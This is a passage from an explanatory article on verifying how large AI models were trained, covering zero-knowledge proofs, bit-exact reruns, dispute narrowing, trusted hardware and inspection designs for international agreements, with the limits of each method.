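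Inference is easier to repeat exactly than training. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that standard software gives bit-identical results on repeated runs, with no special settings and no loss of speed. The auditor has to know the chip model, the software versions, the number format, how the work was split across chips and the batch size. The only truly random results came from a few routines in which many threads add to the same memory location in whatever order they finish. Cankaya also wrote a CPU program that reproduces a 4-billion-parameter model's forward pass bit for bit, as several different Nvidia chips would compute it. None of these tests covered a backward pass, which is where enforcing repeatability slows training.

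The same work exposes a problem with the estimate of 90 constraints, which assumes that the chip multiplies two numbers, adds the product to a running total, and rounds to the nearest value before moving on to the next pair. Cankaya's emulator follows earlier hardware studies, which found that an A100 adds eight products to the total at once, lines them up with the largest, and cuts off any digits outside a 26-bit window. A checker that used the simpler rule would reject honest results from such a chip. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that each type of chip needs its own hand-built checker, so the objection is to the estimated number of constraints rather than to the approach itself. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya says that running such an emulation inside a zero-knowledge proof is an open and intricate problem, and treats these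 proofs as a "tentative plan B" behind rerunning samples on isolated computers.

### Recorders, storage and scope

The recorder needs to hash traffic at 400 gigabits per second or more. Commercial devices can copy network traffic, but rival governments would want hardware that both could inspect, and nobody has built such hardware for this purpose. The auditor must also match the recorded bytes to the numbers in the developer's tables, and Nvidia's communication software has no stable public format that would allow this. Baker and colleagues list both the devices and the analysis of their recordings among the unsolved problems in verifying AI agreements.

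Even a perfect recorder would miss the traffic between chips inside a server, including the partial results they exchange when a developer splits layers across them. The security analysis also assumes that the recorder keeps a secret key safe and doesn't collude with the developer. An attested network card, the design's fallback for early use, would be easier to install but would require trusting its firmware and manufacturer.

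Storage looks manageable for short periods. Keeping 100 versions of the weights of Llama 3.1 405B takes 81 terabytes, or about 400 terabytes with AdamW's two running averages stored at 32 bits per number. The developer needs those averages to rerun an update. The harder problem is that the auditor reveals its selection only when the run ends, by which time the developer would have deleted the early versions. The developer must therefore keep everything or recompute old steps, as it would for parallel provers. The alternative is to audit the run in windows, each with its own secret seed, but the security theorem doesn't cover that version.

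The design also covers only pre-training of dense models, in which every token uses all the weights. It leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and runs spread over several data centers, which are large omissions for a system aimed at frontier developers. In a mixture of experts, the proof would also have to show that the model sent each token to the right experts. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so the proof would have to cover that generation as well.

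Most of the figures are estimates. The researchers measured the slowdown on eight chips and some of the hashing overhead, but they haven't run the complete protocol at scale. For their proving estimates, they assume a million constraints per second on each chip, which they say may be optimistic, and the figure of 90 constraints could be from 50 to 150. Their 36-month timetable depends on parallel progress on 13 open problems.

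### Has anyone proved backpropagation?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say the riskiest of these problems is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the backward pass) with at least a million parameters. They write that this "has never been demonstrated" and that a negative result would force them to redesign the protocol.

Read literally, the statement is false. Sun and colleagues proved backward passes for a network with 10 million parameters in zkDL, and Kaizen did so for another network of that size. VeriLoRA did so for much larger language models, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say earlier in their paper. They also cite zkDL, but not Kaizen.

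A narrower version of the claim, later in the same paper, makes more sense. There the claim is that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. The paper's target is a transformer with at least a million parameters whose proved gradients match the chip's bit for bit. None of the three systems does this, because all of them use whole numbers. So proving the backward pass has been tested, but the floating-point version that the sampling protocol needs has not.

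### Earlier checks of training logs

Other researchers had tried to verify training by sampling, without zero-knowledge proofs. Jia and colleagues proposed the best-known method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The developer keeps a training log like the one in the unlearning example, and a verifier reruns parts of the training. The log also includes signatures of the records, along with the learning rate and other settings. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) formally defines a log as valid if each rerun ends within a distance ε of the logged weights.

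The method's reliability depends on ε, which has to be large enough to allow for rounding differences between machines. Any false step that fits within ε will pass. Later work, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), found the method less reliable than its designers had hoped. Bit-exact reruns would help a great deal, because the verifier could set ε to zero. The 2026 proposal can be seen as proof-of-learning with this repair, plus a zero-knowledge proof so that the verifier doesn't have to see the data.

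In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a statistical approach called proof-of-training-data. A language model briefly fits the data it has just seen unusually well, so its saved checkpoints carry traces of what it trained on and in what order. A verifier can compare these traces with the declared data. As Liu and Sharma point out, finding clear traces of the declared data doesn't rule out that the developer added other data. In their own tests, the method was poor at detecting added data, which is the kind of cheating that matters most for poisoning.

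Two systems from 2026 return to rerunning samples. In *OVIG* (2026), the task fixes the batches in advance, the provider commits to its weights at regular intervals, and a committee reruns randomly chosen intervals. *SciCheck* (2026) uses a similar method for scientific work, but draws its random choices from a source that doesn't exist until the scientist has committed, such as the next block of a blockchain. After each pass over the data, the scientist keeps only the selected segments, which avoids the storage problem. Both systems require the checkers to have the training data, so neither would suit a developer who needs to keep that data secret.

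Liu and Sharma's Training Witnesses comes closest to what a large developer would need. They tested it on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, replaying 1% of the updates. Training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

Their method also deals with the one-in-a-million problem, at least for weights. After each update, the system multiplies every weight matrix by a fixed random matrix and hashes the much smaller result. Suppose a row of weights is (a, b) and the system stores 0.6a + 0.8b. Changing only a changes the stored number. To hide an increase of 1 in a, someone would have to lower b by 0.75. In a long row with many stored numbers, a hidden change has to touch more weights than there are stored numbers, so the system detects sparse tampering whenever it replays the step. In one experiment, Liu and Sharma used an optimizer to search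 for harmful changes that would leave the stored numbers intact, and the system caught every meaningful one.

Detection still depends on replaying a false update. If 1% of steps are replayed, the chance of detecting tampering is 95% with 300 false updates but only 1% with one. In their main tests, Liu and Sharma spread the tampering evenly over the run, which makes it easier to detect.

The system's weak point is that the replays run on the developer's own machines, under a scrambled program that Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't forge or alter. That assumption may be good enough for a research leaderboard, which is what they built the system for, but it is a poor basis for an agreement between governments, which could put far more effort into breaking the program. Liu and Sharma's formal argument still holds if a cryptographic proof replaces the program, but their timings are for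 the scrambled program.

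## What can be verified about a large model without proving its training?

When proving a training run, or even a random sample of it, takes too much computation, a developer can instead prove something about the finished model, let somebody else repeat the run, or train on chips that sign a record of the software they loaded. All of these take far less computation than a full proof, but the checker either learns less about the training or has to trust somebody.

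### Proving how well the finished model performs

zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues presented in October 2026, proves a model's loss on test texts that an auditor picks. A developer who knew the texts in advance could train on them, so the protocol fixes the order of the moves.

The auditor first decides what to measure, normally the loss at predicting the next token, and which values it will accept. The developer writes the model's architecture and this measure as a fixed set of equations and commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the test texts only after this commitment. The developer runs the model on them, announces the loss, and proves it with sumchecks and lookups, working backward from the loss to the first layer. The auditor accepts if the proof is valid and the loss falls within the accepted range. It learns the architecture and the loss, but not the weights or the training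 data.

The proof covers a single forward pass, so the time needed to produce it doesn't depend on how long the model was trained. For one passage of 512 tokens on an A100, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. For the smaller models, the proofs are 17 to 20 megabytes. The developer of one of these models must also commit to its weights once, which takes two to three and a half minutes.

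Liang and colleagues calculated those proving times by timing the main operations separately, on made-up integers in tables of the right size, and adding up the times according to how often each operation occurs in the published model designs. They estimated some of the lookup times from curves. They report no complete proof for a real model reading real text, so a working system may well be slower. The tests also don't show how closely the integer version's loss matches the original model's.

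But faster provers already exist. FlashProve proves the same kind of computation for a model that uses somewhat more parameters per token, and it processes more than 25 times as many tokens per second, though on a faster chip. It would need an extra step to compute the loss, but in Liang and colleagues' system the output layer takes at most 1.5% of the proving time.

A passage of 512 tokens is a small sample. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which further training on biomedical text cut a model's loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99, which means the probability it typically gave the correct next token rose from about 0.27 to 0.37. Some passages are much harder to predict than others, so an auditor would want many of them to detect a change of that size. Proving the loss on 100 passages would take about 3.6 hours for a model with 13 billion parameters.

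### Why a low loss says nothing about the data

The paper calls its system a proof of training, but the loss depends only on the final weights and the test texts. In the one-weight model, training on Ana's record or on its substitute (4, 6) gives the same weight, and so the same loss on every test.

A loss test can favor a provider who ignored a deletion request. Training on Ana's and Ben's records gives a weight of 2.48, and retraining without Ana's gives 1.2. Suppose the auditor tests the model on the record (1, 2.5) and accepts a squared error of up to 0.1. The provider who did nothing passes with an error of 0.0004, while the provider who retrained fails with an error of 1.69.

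The auditor could instead test the model on Ana's record, because an unusually low loss suggests that the model has memorized it. But a model can predict an ordinary sentence well without having seen it, so a low loss is weak evidence of use. A high loss is also weak evidence of deletion, because the provider knows from Ana's request which record the auditor will test. The provider can take a few training steps that raise the loss on her record before it commits, so revealing the test after the commitment doesn't help. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a guarantee about where a model came from.

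### Repeating the run

An auditor can verify training without a proof by repeating it and getting the same weights, but rounding differences between chips can make the two runs diverge. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, prevented this by having the developer keep a log of its rounding. The developer and the auditor both compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round each intermediate result to 32 bits, which removes nearly all the differences between chips.

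A few results land close to a rounding boundary. If both sides round to whole numbers, and the developer's chip computes 2.4999 while the auditor's computes 2.5001, the developer would get 2 and the auditor 3. To prevent this mismatch, the developer logs "down", and the auditor rounds down as well. Near a whole number, following a logged direction could cause a mismatch. If the developer's chip computes 3.0001 and the auditor's computes 2.9999, both round to 3, but an auditor who followed "down" would get 2. The developer therefore logs "ignore" for results near a whole number.

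With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical weights for a 23-million-parameter image classifier trained from scratch and a fine-tuned 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The compressed log for GPT-2 was about 18 megabytes per step, or 180 gigabytes for 10,000 steps, although the auditor needed only a couple of dozen of the logged decisions at each step. One step of a VGG-11 network took 6 seconds, while proving a step of a smaller version with Kaizen takes 15 minutes.

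If a dishonest developer knows which chip the auditor will use, it can work out which results lie near a rounding boundary and use the log to choose the rounding direction that suits it. With 25 such results in a step, it has 2^25 versions to choose from, about 34 million. Srivastava and colleagues found that rounding differences change a model much less than shuffling the data does, so planting a specific backdoor this way looks very hard, but they leave the full analysis to future work.

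### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

When the two sides end with different weights, someone has to decide who is wrong, preferably without a third full run. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Gensyn, a company that builds a network of untrusted computers for machine learning. The client gives the same job to two or more providers. If their answers differ, a referee with little computing power, who can be the client, identifies which provider is wrong.

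Suppose the job has 8,000 steps. Each provider saves its weights and optimizer state every 400 steps and sends the referee the hashes of these 20 copies. The hashes agree at step 2,400 and differ at step 2,800. The providers rerun those 400 steps, saving a copy every 20 steps, and the referee again finds the first difference. Another rerun of 20 steps identifies the first step where their results differ. The reruns add about 5% to each provider's work.

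For that step, each provider lists every operation with hashes of its inputs and outputs, and the referee looks for the first entry that differs. In the six-weight network, both lists might show the same records X and weights W, but one provider reports 28 for the bottom-right entry of the raw product and the other reports 27. The referee computes 3 × (−7) + 6 × 8 = 27 and rejects the first provider. For a large language model, the referee still recomputes only one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

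The providers' results must match to the last bit, so Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that adds numbers in the same order on every chip. On an A100, training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 67% longer with RepOps, and low-rank fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 126% longer. With two providers, the fine-tuning job takes about 4.5 times as much computation as one ordinary run, while VeriLoRA's overhead for proving fine-tuning is a factor of at least 140. At the time, RepOps worked only in 32-bit arithmetic and on a single chip. Developers normally train in 16 bits on many chips, so its overhead relative to normal practice would be higher.

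The client gets the right answer if at least one provider is honest. If they all collude, or all rent the same compromised data center, the referee accepts a false result.

### Newer ways to repeat a run

Gensyn has since removed the single-chip limit. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on a cluster so that anyone can replay any step, bit for bit, on one ordinary computer. The order of the training data doesn't depend on the number of chips, and Gensyn published all the data and code, along with a copy of the model every 100 steps. Replaying the whole run on one machine would take too long, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check one step each.

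If volunteers check every step, they will catch even a single false update, which random sampling usually misses. They would need to coordinate, because covering 100,000 steps by picking them at random would take about 1.2 million checks. OPEN-1B also trains with 8-bit integer quantization from the start. This brings it closer to the integer-only training that proof systems need, though parts of the run, such as combining gradients, still use floating point.

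Another approach leaves the developer's software unchanged. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, worked out how three generations of Nvidia chips add and round, and wrote a program that reproduces their matrix products exactly on an ordinary processor. It matched the chips in every test, on matrices of up to 4,096 by 4,096. An auditor needs to know only which chip the developer used. The program covers only matrix products, so replaying a whole training step would also require exact versions of the other operations.

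*TAO* (2025) accepts small rounding differences instead of eliminating them. It narrows a dispute to one operation and checks whether the claimed result is within a calculated limit on rounding error. If that limit is too loose to be useful, a committee votes on whether to accept the result, using previously measured error levels. As with proof-of-learning, a cheater can hide any change that fits within the tolerance.

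These methods work best for outsourced fine-tuning, where the client supplies the data and can audit the work itself. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for that case, the provider seals its records, including copies of the training state, before the auditor picks steps to replay. In separate tests, 2,100 steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters replayed exactly. As in other sampling schemes, random checks would still usually miss a single false step.

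The auditor can improve on this by concentrating on steps where the loss or the weights change unusually. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this cut the audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of tampering with the learning rate, but increased it by 38% when the provider had skipped updates that didn't look unusual. These savings are optimistic because the researchers knew where the false steps were when they set the number of checks. A provider can also steer the auditor away from false steps by reporting smooth, ordinary-looking values.

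An auditor who repeats a training run sees the data and the weights, so it can search the data for stolen records or copyrighted books, which a zero-knowledge proof doesn't allow. But needing that access rules out most checks on a leading developer. Repeating a frontier run would also double its cost. A full proof would cost far more, but only a few companies have enough chips to repeat the run, and most of them compete with the developer.

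### Trusted hardware

Some processors, including Nvidia's H100, can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for, producing a signed statement called an attestation. If the training program also puts hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and the final weights into the statement, the checker learns, without seeing the data or the weights, that this program turned those inputs into that model on a genuine chip.

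An attestation covers only the software and the values that the program reports. It doesn't show that the program is free of bugs, that the data is authentic, or that no other chip did part of the training.

Only this one of the three substitutes keeps both data and weights private while covering the whole training process. It is much faster than a proof, though Srivastava and colleagues mention a performance penalty without giving a figure. It requires trusting the chip maker and the design of the protected area, as Xia and colleagues point out. Srivastava and colleagues add that the guarantee fails if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one chip. When a large developer is being checked, the possible attacker is the developer itself, which owns thousands of such chips and can take them apart.

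### Rerunning samples in a sealed room

Governments that distrust each other would have to agree on a chip maker, which Cankaya considers unrealistic. In a 2026 working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, he notes that researchers have hidden sabotage in chips by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear inspectors have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

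He prefers to rerun random samples in an isolated room inside the developer's own data center. Recorders on the network cables send the inspectors hashes of the traffic. When the inspectors challenge some of these hashes, the developer feeds the original data into the room, where at least three separately built groups of computers repeat the computation. The developer trusts one group, the inspectors another and a third party the last. Only a short verdict leaves the room, and only after the groups' answers agree. The inspectors would therefore never see the data, although their machines would process it.

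That creates its own risk, because a malicious machine could signal to its owner by giving wrong answers on purpose. Each deliberate fault leaks one bit, so the two sides would have to agree on a maximum number of faults. Cankaya also proposes that a small, simple device hold the developer's claimed result while a fast but untrusted chip repeats the calculation. The chip can't fake a match if it doesn't have access to the claimed result.

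He wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The design is still a draft with many open questions. It suits inference better than training, because monitoring a training run would mean enclosing the whole cluster or tapping much faster links. His fallback is zero-knowledge proofs, which are appealing because no inspector's machine would have to process the developer's secrets.

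### Matching claims to methods

To verify claims about training data, a checker needs evidence about the training itself. Liu and Sharma's system replays a small share of the updates on the developer's machine and records a hash of every batch. A checker can then test whether a particular text was in the training data. The test matches hashes, so it would probably miss a reworded copy.

To support a claim that it deleted a record, a provider can retrain the model without that record and have an auditor or a trusted chip verify the retraining. Neither method would detect a copy of the record on another disk, and neither would a proof of unlearning.

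A minimum amount of computation is easier to verify than a maximum. A customer who paid for 1,000 training steps can use a rerun or an attestation to check that the provider did at least that much work. A regulator enforcing a ceiling needs to know that the developer did no more than it declared. Starting from public random weights rules out hidden earlier training of the same model, but only monitoring all the developer's chips, as in Cankaya's design, could reveal a separate, undeclared run.

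| Claim | Full proof of training | Proof of the final loss | Repeating the run | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model came from this dataset | Yes, but only for small models so far | No | Yes, if the auditor may see the data | Yes, if the checker trusts the chip maker |
| A record was removed | Yes, if the provider retrains | No | Yes, if the auditor repeats the retraining | Yes, if the retraining runs on the trusted chips |
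| The model reaches a stated loss | Needs a separate proof of the loss | Yes | Yes, by running the test | Yes, if the test runs on the trusted chips |
| Training used at least the stated computation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training used no more than the stated computation | Only from a public random start | No | Only from a public random start | Only from a public random start |
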